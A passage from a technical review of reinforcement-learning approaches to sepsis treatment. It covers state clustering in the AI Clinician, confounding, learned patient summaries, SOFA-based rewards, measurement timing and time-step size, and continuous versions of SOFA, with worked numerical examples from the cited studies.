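|---|---|---|
| 200 who are short of fluid | 90% | 75% |
| 200 who have too much fluid | 60% | 85% |

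If the state separated the two groups, the best policy would give each group the right treatment, and 350 of the 400 would survive. If the whole cluster had to get a single recommendation, the best choice would be norepinephrine, and 320 would survive.

The program may not find even that, because the clinicians who treated these patients could tell the groups apart. Suppose they chose the better treatment for 90% of each group. Of the 200 patients who received fluid, 180 needed it and 174 survived (87%). Of the 200 who received norepinephrine, 168 survived (84%). Fluid looks better within the cluster, so the program recommends it for everyone. Only 300 patients would survive under that policy, compared with 342 under the clinicians.

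This is confounding, in which something missing from the state affects both the treatment and the outcome. A finer reward would not help, since the existing one already scored every death correctly.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code and looked for clusters in which the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than clinicians gave. One of these clusters had mostly normal readings and appeared 632 times in the training data. The clinicians' most common choice, made 161 times, was no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid, about enough to keep an intravenous line open. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, a combination that clinicians had chosen six times.

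One patient in this cluster was recovering well from coronary bypass surgery, and her doctors were using drugs to remove fluid. Ji and colleagues concluded that the recommended doses would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. The state did not include the reason she was in intensive care, and a continuous state with the same variables would also have omitted it.

The policy favoured the rare doses because all six patients who received them survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the common treatment. This is very weak evidence, because even if the larger doses made no difference, six patients with the same 92% chance of survival would all survive about 60% of the time.

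Clustering also hides changes within a cluster. If a patient's mean arterial pressure falls from 68 to 61 mmHg but the nearest cluster centre stays the same, the model records no change and recommends the same doses. Near a boundary between clusters, a trivial change in one reading can change the recommendation. When Ji and colleagues simulated patients with the model, blood pressure hardly rose in the window after a vasopressor dose, although the real drug acts within half an hour. This may be partly because they could only plot each cluster's median reading, which would not show a rise within a cluster.

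Most of a patient's recent history is also lost. A patient whose lactate fell from 8 to 4 mmol/L over the past four hours can be in the same cluster as one whose lactate rose from 2 to 4. Some history enters the state through running totals such as fluid balance.

To check the model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient records. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average length was 14.5 steps, compared with 14.4. Ji and colleagues found that the lengths were distributed differently despite the similar averages. Most real records have a middling length, whereas simulated records are most often short and become steadily rarer as length increases. They attribute this partly to the many real records that stop at the 20-step limit while the patient is still in intensive care, which the model treats as discharges or deaths. Because the state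 doesn't include the time elapsed, the model spreads these endings over the whole stay and predicts that some very sick patients will leave within hours.

### Clusters define the state, not the reward

The AI Clinician's 750 clusters define only its states. People sometimes call its reward coarse because of the clusters, but the program receives +100 when a patient survives, however many clusters there are. The Q-values are coarse, since the program stores only one for each cluster and action, but these are learned estimates rather than rewards.

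The reward gives little information about individual steps, but Komorowski and colleagues chose it for clinical reasons unrelated to clustering. In their reply to critics, they cite trials suggesting that treatment aimed at improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can ultimately worsen survival. They therefore preferred to reward the outcome that matters to patients.

Clusters make a reward coarse only if the designer computes the reward from them. For example, a designer could define each cluster's severity as the percentage of its patients who died, and award one point for each percentage point by which a patient's severity falls. A patient who moves from a cluster with 20% mortality to one with 12% would earn 8 points, while a patient who improves just as much without leaving the cluster would earn nothing. A SOFA-based reward has the same fault, because it misses improvement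 within a grade.

### Using the readings directly

*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the clusters with a continuous state of 47 variables but kept the four-hour windows and the 25 actions. Its only reward came at the end, +15 if the patient survived the hospital stay and −15 if the patient died. Raghu and colleagues introduced their SOFA and lactate reward in a later paper.

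A table of Q-values no longer works with such a state, because hardly any two patients have the same 47 readings. Raghu and colleagues instead used a neural network that takes the readings and returns a Q-value for each of the 25 actions. The network uses the same weights for all patients, so training on one patient's data also changes its estimates for others. To limit overestimation, one copy of the network selects the best next action and a second copy estimates that action's value. The network also separately estimates the value of the patient's state and how much each action adds to it.

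In a second version, an autoencoder processed the readings first. An autoencoder is a network that learns to re-encode its input in a form from which it can reconstruct the original. Raghu and colleagues trained theirs so that only a few of its units were active at a time, hoping that this simpler description would make the doses easier to learn. They estimated these results on held-out patients:

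| Policy | Expected return | Estimated hospital mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 9.87 | 13.9% |
| Network using the readings | 10.16 | 12.8% |
| Network using the autoencoder | 10.73 | 11.2% |

The central estimates for physicians and the autoencoder version differ by 2.7 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 3.6 points, equals the gap between the top of the physicians' error range and the bottom of the autoencoder's.

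These results do not show that a continuous state is better than clusters, because the comparison includes no policy learned from clusters. Raghu and colleagues built a model with 1,250 clusters, but they used it to estimate the value of the physicians' treatment and to convert expected returns into mortality, so the estimates for the continuous policies also depend on a clustered model.

The autoencoder version also did badly on another check. Mortality fell as doctors' fluid doses moved further from its recommendations. If the recommendations were good, mortality should have been lowest among patients who received similar amounts.

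### Learned summaries of a patient's history

A list of current readings still omits how the patient reached them. To include that history, researchers can train an encoder, a neural network that compresses the record so far into a short numerical summary, and use the summary as the state. Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared seven encoders in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, using data from 19,418 MIMIC-III patients with 33 readings per window. They trained each encoder together with a second network that predicted the next readings from the summary and the doses. A summary that supports good predictions should retain the useful parts of the history.

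Six of the encoders used the patient's history and one used only the current window. Killian and colleagues trained a policy on each encoder's summary with batch-constrained Q-learning. A neural controlled differential equation (CDE), an encoder designed for measurements taken at irregular times, produced the best policy by a clear margin. Two simpler history-based encoders also beat the single-window one, but the other three did worse, so history helps only if the encoder can extract it from a limited number of records.

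Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality. The CDE had the second-highest prediction error of the seven, and the encoder with the lowest error led to a worse policy than the one that ignored history. Prediction stopped improving once summaries were longer than about 64 numbers. Killian and colleagues used the same learning algorithm for every state, so their study compares states more cleanly than most, but it did not include clusters.

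They also tried to make the summaries reflect how ill the patient was by training the encoder to produce numbers that correlated with SOFA and two other severity scores, SAPS II and OASIS. This separated survivors from non-survivors more clearly in most of the summaries they plotted, but did not improve the predictions or the policies.

Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, disputes that finding. Gao used the same cohort and the same 33 readings, but only the CDE encoder. It updates its summary by the rule

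dh = f(h) do,

where o is the list of readings, h is the summary and f is a neural network. In words, each change in the readings moves the summary by an amount that depends on the summary so far. A rise in lactate can therefore have a different effect in a patient who had been improving than in one who had been getting worse.

The encoder learns by minimising

prediction error − λ · (ρ for SOFA + ρ for SAPS II + ρ for OASIS),

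where each ρ is the correlation between the summary and a severity score, and λ sets how much the correlations count. The reward for the dosing policy is separate. It is +1 for survival and −1 for death at the end of the record, and 0 at every other step. SOFA therefore helps to shape Gao's state but plays no part in the reward. The summary remains continuous even though SOFA itself moves in whole points.

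Gao found that CDE training can become unstable. If it continues for too long, the errors on training patients and on held-out patients rise together. (In ordinary overfitting, the training error keeps falling.) Gao therefore stopped training once the errors were low and steady and the correlation with severity was high enough. With summaries of 64 numbers, the estimated returns were:

| Training of the encoder | Estimated return |
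|---|---|
| Stopped early, with the severity term | 0.9195 |
| Stopped early, without the severity term | 0.6381 |
| Continued too long, with the severity term | 0.0000003 |

Gao concludes that tracking severity helps, and that Killian and colleagues missed the benefit because they trained for a fixed number of rounds and did not check for instability.

The size of the benefit is doubtful. If the returns are undiscounted, the return of 0.9195 with the severity term corresponds to 96% survival, and the return of 0.6381 without it corresponds to 82%. Survival in the data was 90.8%, so the version without the term appears to do worse than the clinicians. Its return is also below the roughly 0.775 that Gao quotes from earlier work. The severity term may look so useful partly because the version without it performed unusually badly.

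Gao searched a grid of more than 18,000 combinations of settings, chose the one with the highest estimated return on the validation patients, and reported results for those same patients, which tends to inflate the best score. Gao also acknowledges that the estimates can vary widely depending on how strictly the policy has to follow clinicians' choices. The return of almost exactly zero probably reflects a failed estimate, as Gao suggests, rather than a policy under which half the patients would die.

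### Inspection and sparse data

Clusters make a policy easier to check. Ji and colleagues could count how often clinicians had given each dose in a cluster, look up the cluster's typical readings and compare the recommendation with individual patients' notes. Komorowski and colleagues used similar counts to defend the AI Clinician, reporting that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 clusters. A neural network returns a Q-value without a count, so the developer needs a separate model of clinicians' choices to find out whether the records support that value.

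Counting does not prevent errors from sparse data, though. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 clusters in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the recommended action. Clinicians chose it 6.4 times per cluster on average, compared with 154.5 times for the most common action. In 99 of these clusters the most common action included no vasopressor, but in 87 the policy recommended one. The 100 clusters made up about a quarter of the training data. Requiring more than five examples of an action would have excluded some of these recommendations, and researchers can identify them directly from the counts.

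Clusters also avoid a source of instability. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes the "deadly triad" of features that can make learning unstable when combined: learning from decisions made under another policy, approximating values with a function such as a neural network, and updating estimates from other estimates. Q-learning with a neural network on hospital records has all three. The AI Clinician stores a separate value for each cluster and action, so it does not need the approximation. Its values also stay between −100 and 100 because each is an average of discounted final rewards.

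A neural network's Q-values have no such built-in limit. Raghu and colleagues added a training penalty for Q-values outside the range from −15 to 15 and limited the learning targets to the same range, although no real return in their system could exceed 15. Their network has a little over 20,000 weights, close to the 18,750 entries in the AI Clinician's table. The main difference is that changing one table entry affects only one cluster and action, while changing one weight can alter the Q-values of many patients. Sharing weights helps when similar patients respond alike, because the network can combine evidence that separate clusters would divide. But where records are sparse, shared weights can also carry an error from common cases to rare ones.

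Some designs try to get the benefits of both. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* describes a system by Peng's group that switches between a neural network and a method that relies on similar past patients, depending on the patient's treatment history. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* limits the sepsis state to a selected set of clinically relevant variables instead of using a very large intensive-care record. With fewer variables, the patient's course is easier to model and more of the recorded patients resemble one another, but the developer has to decide in advance which differences between patients matter.

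## Faults that a smoother score does not remove

Replacing SOFA's grades with smooth curves would remove the jumps at the cut-offs, but it would not change the score's inputs or their timing. The circulation score would still depend on what the doctor prescribes as well as on the patient's condition. Many laboratory values are hours old by the time the learning algorithm uses them, and the usual four-hour windows can make a dose appear to come before the reading that prompted it.

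### How treatment enters the score

Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg at 08:00 and is on no vasopressor. The doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.08 µg/kg/min, and by noon the pressure is 71. The circulation grade depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | 08:00 | Noon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SOFA | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| SOFA-2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| cxSOFA | 1.6 | 3.8 | +2.2 |
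| SOFA's blood-pressure grades alone | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the last rule records an improvement. The largest penalty comes from cxSOFA, the continuous version that Liu and colleagues built. Its norepinephrine term is 3 plus ten times the dose, so even a trace of the drug scores just over 3, and the score still jumps when treatment starts. (These figures follow the formula that Liu and colleagues apparently intended. As printed, it takes the smaller of the dose term and a yes-or-no value, which would cap the norepinephrine term at 1.)

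The original SOFA score skips cardiovascular grade 2 for patients on norepinephrine because that grade is defined by the use of dobutamine or low-dose dopamine. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* (2026) notes that grade 2 has become less common since norepinephrine became the first-line drug.

If nothing else changes, the two-point rise lowers the reward by 0.25 under Raghu and colleagues' design and by 1.2 under Wu and colleagues'. When the patient later comes off the drug with a pressure above 70, the grade falls from 3 to 0, so the episode as a whole is rewarded as a one-point fall in the score. But if the patient is still on norepinephrine when the record ends, the penalty is never reversed. To offset it, the drug has to raise the chance of survival by about 0.8 percentage points under Raghu and colleagues' reward, or 2.5 under Wu and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues'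 reward also penalizes the level of the score, so a rise in the total from 6 to 8 lowers the reward by another 0.24 at every further step on the drug.

The reward can also penalize the wrong treatment. Liu and colleagues' program chooses only heparin doses, so if a doctor starts norepinephrine during a step, the change in score counts against the heparin dose given in that step.

### When the penalty is fair

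A patient who needs norepinephrine to maintain a blood pressure of 71 is sicker than one who maintains it without the drug, and a score that left out the drug would be the same for both. Norepinephrine can also cause harm. Grade 3 is a reasonable description of how ill the patient is at noon.

The reward misjudges the dose if the designer bases it on the change in score between 08:00 and noon. The patient's blood vessels were already failing at 08:00, and the circulation grade was only 1 because nobody had treated the patient yet. If the doctor had withheld the drug and the pressure had stayed at 62, the grade would have stayed at 1. The reward therefore favours leaving the patient untreated for that step, at least until the harm shows up in another organ or in the final outcome.

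The same two-point penalty would be fair if the patient did not need the drug, for example because the pressure was 68, the patient was alert and passing urine, and a little more fluid would have been enough. The SOFA circulation grade changes by the same amount in both cases, so a reward based on it cannot distinguish necessary from unnecessary treatment.

Doctors' habits affect the score too. If one doctor aims for a blood pressure of 65 and another for 75, the second will give more norepinephrine to the same patient. Lambden and colleagues acknowledge that blood-pressure targets can confound the circulation grade, but consider this manageable in a trial with a defined target, where a difference in drug use between the groups reflects a difference in need. Hospital records combine the decisions of many doctors with different targets, so a difference in drug use may reflect the doctor's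 target rather than the patient's need.

A designer who wants to discourage vasopressors can add a separate penalty and choose its size, but should first remove the dose from the severity score. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), the simulated benchmark with the smoothed SOFA reward mentioned earlier, counts the dose twice in its reward. Its circulation grade depends only on the vasopressor dose, and the reward also subtracts a penalty for that dose. A separate safety measure counts high doses as violations.

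The MedGym simulator describes a sepsis patient with six readings, and blood pressure is not one of them. The reward therefore cannot directly reflect the main benefit of vasopressors, which is raising blood pressure. In the simulator's medical equations, vasopressors raise lactate, reduce urine output, and have no beneficial effect. A neural network trained on patient records can correct these equations, but unless it has learned a benefit from the data, the reward encourages a program trained in this simulator to give as little vasopressor as possible.

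### Other treatments that change the score

Several other treatments affect SOFA, and some improve the score without improving the organ:

| Treatment | Effect on the original SOFA score |
|---|---|
| Starting a ventilator at a PaO₂/FiO₂ of 180 | Lung grade rises from 2 to 3 with no change in the lungs |
| Platelet transfusion | Coagulation grade can fall although the cause of the low count remains |
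| Dialysis | Kidney grade can fall because the machine removes creatinine |
| Adding vasopressin so that norepinephrine can fall from 0.12 to 0.08 µg/kg/min | Circulation grade falls from 4 to 3 |

The last case arises because the original score has no entry for vasopressin, a second drug that narrows blood vessels. Lambden and colleagues recommend converting other vasopressors to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, with 0.04 units of vasopressin per minute counted as 0.1 µg/kg/min. With this conversion, the patient's total support is 0.18 µg/kg/min, so the grade stays at 4 and the apparent improvement disappears.

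A reward can have the same problem without using SOFA. *ABC’S of AI* (2026) examines OVISS, a reinforcement learning study of vasopressin that assigned +1 to each reduction in norepinephrine dose and −20 to death. The paper warns that small, repeated rewards like this can add up and influence the policy too strongly. Without discounting, twenty dose reductions would offset the penalty for a death, and doctors add vasopressin partly to make such reductions possible.

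SOFA-2 reduces the norepinephrine penalty. It also counts other vasopressors and dialysis, which corrects the vasopressin and dialysis cases above. But a patient who starts dialysis now moves straight to kidney grade 4, so a reward based on changes in SOFA-2 would penalize starting dialysis.

### Old measurements

A monitor can report blood pressure continuously, but measuring platelets, bilirubin and creatinine requires a blood sample. Lambden and colleagues advise clinical trials to measure the laboratory parts of SOFA daily if possible. With one test a day, five of every six four-hour windows contain no new result. Developers usually fill the gaps by carrying the last value forward or by drawing a straight line between two results (linear interpolation). Liu and colleagues used both methods.

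Suppose a patient's platelet count is 140 thousand per µL at 06:00 and 80 at 18:00, with no test in between. The table gives the change in the cxSOFA coagulation grade for each step:

| Step | Last value carried forward | Straight line between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 to 10:00 | 0 | +0.42 |
| 10:00 to 14:00 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 14:00 to 18:00 | +1.11 | +0.35 |

With the last value carried forward, the score stays flat for eight hours and then jumps, even though cxSOFA is a continuous function. The change is then attributed to the dose given at 14:00, though the fall may have begun at 07:00. Straight-line interpolation spreads the fall evenly over the eight hours, but that timing is invented. It also puts a count of 120 into the state at 10:00, which neither a doctor nor a bedside program could have known then, because it depends on a blood sample that had not yet been taken.

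The coma score can stay out of date for longer. Doctors cannot reliably assess consciousness in a sedated patient, so Lambden and colleagues recommend carrying forward the last score from before intubation. If there is none, they assume a normal score of 15. They allow a formal assessment from 24 hours after a sedative infusion stops, if the bedside clinician is satisfied that the drug no longer affects the result. For a patient sedated for three days, changes in brain function therefore do not affect the reward for at least 18 four-hour steps.

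The age of a measurement is also related to how ill the patient is. Wang and colleagues point out that clinicians time measurements according to the patient's condition. Sicker patients are therefore likely to be tested more often, although the difference probably varies between hospitals. Lambden and colleagues warn that filling in missing values may introduce bias when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. If a patient gets worse unnoticed, the record keeps the last good result, and the reward stays neutral while the treatment is failing.

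Testing frequency can change the total reward even when two patients recover identically. Suppose lactate falls steadily from 4 to 2 mmol/L over 12 hours in both patients, but doctors test one every four hours and the other only at the start and end. Under Raghu and colleagues' lactate term, the first patient receives three rewards of about 1.17, or 3.5 in total. The second receives one reward of 1.9, because the tanh function limits the credit for a single large fall.

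### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Shorter windows combine fewer events, but they don't make laboratory tests more frequent. With one creatinine test a day and one-hour windows, 23 of every 24 values are carried forward from an earlier test. Longer windows can miss events. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) acknowledges that its 24-hour steps may miss rapid falls in blood pressure and increases in vasopressor dose.

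Four-hour time steps have been usual since the AI Clinician. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps, and compares steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Sun and Tang used the same patients, training and test split, 38 input variables and learning algorithm for every step size, but tuned the network that summarizes each patient's history separately for each one.

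The reward was +100 for survival and 0 for death, with no intermediate rewards. The study therefore tests how step size affects the state and the choice of doses, but not how shorter steps affect a SOFA-based reward.

To make the doses comparable, Sun and Tang scaled the five fluid levels to the length of the step. For example, level 2 means 125 to 250 mL per hour, which is 500 to 1,000 mL in a four-hour step. Vasopressor doses are already rates, so they needed no scaling.

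Sun and Tang also tested each policy on data with every step size, which required a rule for matching actions. If a four-hour policy recommends level 2 and the test data have one-hour steps, level 2 applies to all four hours. A one-hour policy tested on four-hour data receives the patient's state only once per window. Sun and Tang repeated its first recommendation for the remaining three hours, added up the fluid and chose the four-hour level with the greatest overlap. For vasopressors, they took the highest level. This matching lets all policies be tested on the same patients, but on coarser data it prevents a one-hour policy from changing treatment after an hour, which is its main advantage.

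The estimated returns below come from the more stable of two versions of the algorithm. The evaluation did not discount future rewards, so a return of 95 corresponds to 95% survival. The clinicians' return was 94.09.

| Step size of the test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 96.26 | 97.58 | 93.33 |
| 2 hours | 93.48 | 95.16 | 91.35 | 91.80 |
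| 4 hours | 94.87 | 94.87 | 94.92 | 94.37 |
| 8 hours | 94.12 | 94.13 | 92.66 | 94.06 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall. Only the two-hour policy beats the clinicians in every row, though by just 0.04 in the last. The evidence for a real difference is weak, because 15 of the 16 confidence intervals include the clinicians' result. A four-hour policy has the highest figure, 97.58, but this estimate is based on the equivalent of only about 26 patients whose treatment resembled the policy's choices.

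The ranking changed with the other version of the algorithm, which used a neural network to model clinicians' choices during training. On eight-hour data, its four-hour policy had the highest estimate, 97.08. Another of its estimates, 96.88 for an eight-hour policy on two-hour data, is based on the equivalent of about two patients.

The step size also changed the effect of discounting, because the discount factor during training was 0.99 per step in every case. A one-day delay in the survival reward therefore lowers its value by 21% with one-hour steps and by 3% with eight-hour steps, so the incentive for early discharge was stronger with shorter steps. To match a discount of 0.99 per four hours, the one-hour policy would need about 0.9975 per step.

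### Readings and doses in the wrong order

A window contains both readings and doses, and the developer has to decide which came first. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure drops from 75 to 55 mmHg at 08:00. The doctor starts norepinephrine just after the 09:00 reading, and the pressure returns to 75 within the hour. With hourly readings, the record looks like this:

| Window | Blood pressure readings | Average | Norepinephrine |
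|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00 to 08:00 | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | None |
| 08:00 to 12:00 | 55, 55, 75, 75 | 65 | Started after 09:00 |
| 12:00 to 16:00 | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | Continued |

The drug raised the pressure by 20 mmHg, but the program may learn something else, depending on how the developer pairs readings with doses:

| Pairing | Pressure before the dose | Pressure after the dose | Apparent effect |
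|---|---|---|---|
| Readings and dose from the same window | 65 | 75 | +10 |
| Readings from the window before the dose | 75 | 65 | −10 |
| Actual times | 55 | 75 | +20 |

In the first pairing, the state includes two readings taken after the drug had started working. This is look-ahead bias, in which later information enters an earlier state. The program learns when to give norepinephrine from a pressure of 65, a value the doctor never saw. At the bedside, it would have to decide at a pressure of 55, before the later readings were taken.

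The second pairing prevents this, because every reading in the state comes from before the dose window. Sun and Tang use it, following earlier work by Tang's group. But the drop in pressure and the doctor's response happened within the same window, so the record now puts the dose before the drop, and a drug that rescued the patient appears to have caused the problem. A reward based on a smooth function of blood pressure would penalize the drug too, because the averages are already wrong.

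### What resampling did in a simulated trial

The second kind of error is common in real records. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients who received insulin infusions and found about 41,000 cases in which a high or low glucose reading led to a matching change in the insulin dose. Sorting the data into fixed windows reversed the order of the reading and the dose change in more than 70% of these cases, even though they took readings from the window before the dose. The share rose with the length of the window.

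The figure is high because doctors reacted quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. If a reading and a response 14 minutes apart occur at random times, they fall in the same one-hour window about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window about 94% of the time. Similar errors seem likely in sepsis records, because vasopressors also act within minutes and doctors adjust them quickly, but Frost and colleagues did not measure errors in those records.

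Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences with 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. They changed the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. A competent but imperfect program treated the virtual patients and produced the training records. They trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions divided into 10-minute, two-hour and four-hour steps, then tested the resulting policies on new virtual patients.

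The two algorithms that learn from rewards did best with the original timing and clearly outperformed the program that had produced the data. With four-hour windows, every algorithm did worse than that program, and returns were up to 60% lower than with the original records. The 10-minute version contained no averages, but it split one long decision into many short ones. Only one algorithm then outperformed that program, and only modestly.

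The reward in this experiment was already continuous in blood glucose, apart from a large penalty for dangerously extreme values. Frost and colleagues summed the rewards within each window instead of grading them. The damage therefore came from the altered timing and averaging, and a smoother reward would not have prevented it.

Frost and colleagues estimated each policy's return from the same processed records, as most researchers must when they cannot test a policy on patients, and these estimates did not reveal the damage. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour windows, the estimates predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those of the original program, but in the simulator these policies only matched that program or did worse. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the original and 10-minute records.

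An earlier version, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), set out to test both the harm and the failure to detect it, using a simple navigation game as well as the diabetes simulator. The journal version reports very similar losses in the game. These results are strong evidence that resampling can cause harm, but the size of the effect may differ in sepsis. Decisions in the simulator came at random times, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulated patients also had far fewer readings than patients in intensive care, which may have made the loss of detail more serious.

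Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original decision times. The learning equation then becomes

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ^Δt · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted sum of the rewards during that time. If γ is 0.99 per hour, the program multiplies the value of the next state by 0.99 after a one-hour decision and by about 0.96 after a four-hour one. A dose can then last as long as it did in reality, and the developer does not need to average the readings around it.

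### Checks a designer can run

The designer can first recompute the score without drug doses, grading circulation from blood pressure alone and leaving the other organs unchanged, then list every step in which the reward changes sign as a result. In most of these steps, a doctor will probably have started, stopped or adjusted a vasopressor. A clinician's review of a sample can show how often the original reward penalized necessary treatment. The dose-free score is a poor replacement on its own because, like NEWS2, it does not account for vasopressors. Training one policy with each score, while keeping the state and the algorithm fixed, would show how much the dose term affects the recommendations.

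To deal with old measurements, the designer needs to store the time of each test next to its value. The designer can then calculate the share of reward steps that contain a new result for each organ. When the values at the start and end of a step come from the same blood sample, the designer should mark that organ's change as unknown instead of recording it as zero. Adding the age of each value to the state lets the program distinguish a fresh lactate of 2 from one that is 20 hours old. However, the program may also learn from one hospital's testing habits, which may differ elsewhere.

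A script can check the order of events. For every step, the last reading in the state must come before the dose decision, and the readings that determine the reward must come after it. Linear interpolation fails this test whenever it uses a later result to fill an earlier gap. The designer should also confirm that the reward is stored with the dose that preceded it, since an error of one row credits the patient's recovery to the next dose.

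Running an artificial patient with a known answer through the same software also helps. For the patient whose pressure fell to 55 mmHg and recovered after norepinephrine, the processed record should show a rise of 20 mmHg after the drug. If it shows a rise of 10, later readings have entered the state. If it shows a fall, the windows have reversed the order of events.

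## Turning SOFA into a continuous score

Smoothing replaces each organ's steps with a curve, so any change in a reading changes the score a little. This can correct the errors from bins and cut-offs. The designer still has to choose the shape of the curve, and a poor choice can be worse than the steps.

### Two ways to smooth a step

One method fits a curve through SOFA's cut-offs, which for platelets are 150, 100, 50 and 20 thousand per µL. The designer gives each cut-off a score, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and joins the points with straight lines or a polynomial.

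The other method keeps the steps but makes each one gradual. It uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The SOFA platelet grade is the number of cut-offs that the count is below. The smooth version adds up a sigmoid, σ((cut-off − count) / w), for each of the four cut-offs, where the width w sets how gradual each step is. Each sigmoid equals 0.5 at its cut-off and is within 0.05 of 0 or 1 three widths away.

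The table shows how many points the platelet score worsens for three falls in the count:

| Scoring rule | 149 to 102 | 102 to 99 | 140 to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cxSOFA (fitted curve) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Sigmoids with a width of 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoids with a width of 15 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

With a width of 2, the score is continuous, but it still barely changes during a fall from 140 to 110 and changes too sharply near 100. With a width of 15, it behaves much like the fitted curve. A continuous score therefore solves the problem only if its slope is reasonable both at and between the cut-offs.

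The designer also chooses where the curve starts and stops rising. If it starts to rise only when the platelet count falls below 150, changes within the healthy range do not affect the reward. Starting it higher would reward or penalize those changes. A curve that keeps rising below 20 can register further decline in the sickest patients, whom SOFA groups in a single open-ended bin. Upper and lower limits keep extreme readings from producing scores outside the range of 0 to 4.

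The curves sit at different heights relative to the SOFA grades. At a platelet count of 100, for example, the cxSOFA curve gives about 1 and the sigmoids give about 1.5. This makes little difference to a reward based on changes in the score, because a constant shift cancels out. But a reward based on the score itself, such as Huang and colleagues' penalty above a SOFA of 6, would need a new cut-off.

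### The lung and platelet curves in cxSOFA

Liu and colleagues built cxSOFA by fitting a separate curve for each organ and adding up the six results. The lung score is a straight line,

lung score = max(0, 4 − R/100),

where R is PaO₂/FiO₂ in mmHg. The platelet score is a cubic polynomial,

platelet score = max(0, 4 − 0.0573p + 0.0004075p² − 0.000001367p³),

where p is the count in thousands per µL. These are some values under both scores:

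| Reading | SOFA grade | cxSOFA score |
|---|---|---|
| PaO₂/FiO₂ 195, on a ventilator | 3 | 2.05 |
| PaO₂/FiO₂ 105, on a ventilator | 3 | 2.95 |
| PaO₂/FiO₂ 98, on a ventilator | 4 | 3.02 |
| Platelets 149 | 1 | 0 |
| Platelets 102 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Platelets 99 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Platelets 15 | 4 | 3.23 |
| Platelets 5 | 4 | 3.72 |

Both curves stay at or below the SOFA grade over most of their range and reach 4 only at a reading of zero. They also keep rising within SOFA's open-ended top bins, so a fall in platelets from 15 to 5 raises the score by about half a point.

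Starting ventilation can worsen a patient's SOFA score. The continuous lung formula avoids this by using the same line with and without a ventilator. The circulation score still depends on drug doses.

The reward in Liu and colleagues' system is the score at the start of a step minus the score at the end. Suppose a ventilated patient's oxygenation improves substantially while the platelet count barely changes:

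| Organ | Before | After | Reward under SOFA | Reward under cxSOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (PaO₂/FiO₂) | 110 | 190 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Blood clotting (platelets) | 102 | 99 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | −1 | +0.75 |

SOFA penalizes the step and cxSOFA rewards it. Most clinicians would probably prefer the cxSOFA reward here, because a difference of three between two platelet counts could easily be measurement error.

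The cubic also penalizes a fall in a nearly normal platelet count more than an equal fall in a lower count, for no clinical reason. SOFA's bins from 150 to 100 and from 100 to 50 are equally wide, so straight lines would give every fall of 10 in that range the same penalty of 0.2. On the cubic, the penalty is 0.24 for a fall from 145 to 135 and 0.17 for a fall from 105 to 95.

Liu and colleagues also use the six organ scores as the state. *Value function assessment to different RL algorithms for heparin treatment policy* (2024) describes the group's earlier model, which used SOFA scores as states. With cxSOFA, the program can distinguish platelet counts of 149 and 102, but it still receives only one number per organ. For example, a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg and no drugs and a patient with normal pressure on dobutamine both score 2 for circulation. Liu and colleagues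 report lower mortality with cxSOFA than with SOFA, but they changed the state and the reward together, so the smoother reward may not be the cause.

### Which printed formulas hold up

Several of the other cxSOFA formulas do not work as printed. Substituting ordinary readings into them gives these results:

| Organ and measure | Result of the printed formula |
|---|---|
| Lungs, platelets | Consistent with the SOFA cut-offs |
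| Brain: coma score | Consistent with the cut-offs, but the deepest coma (3) scores only 3.6 |
| Liver: bilirubin | One term lacks its variable; even with it restored, the curve rises, falls below zero and rises again |
| Circulation: norepinephrine and epinephrine | At most 1, whatever the dose |
| Circulation: dopamine | 2 for a patient who receives none |
| Circulation: blood pressure | No upper limit, so a pressure of 40 mmHg scores 6 |
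| Kidneys: creatinine | 0 at every realistic level |
| Kidneys: urine output | 3.9 at 500 mL per day but 3.3 at 200, so less urine improves the score |

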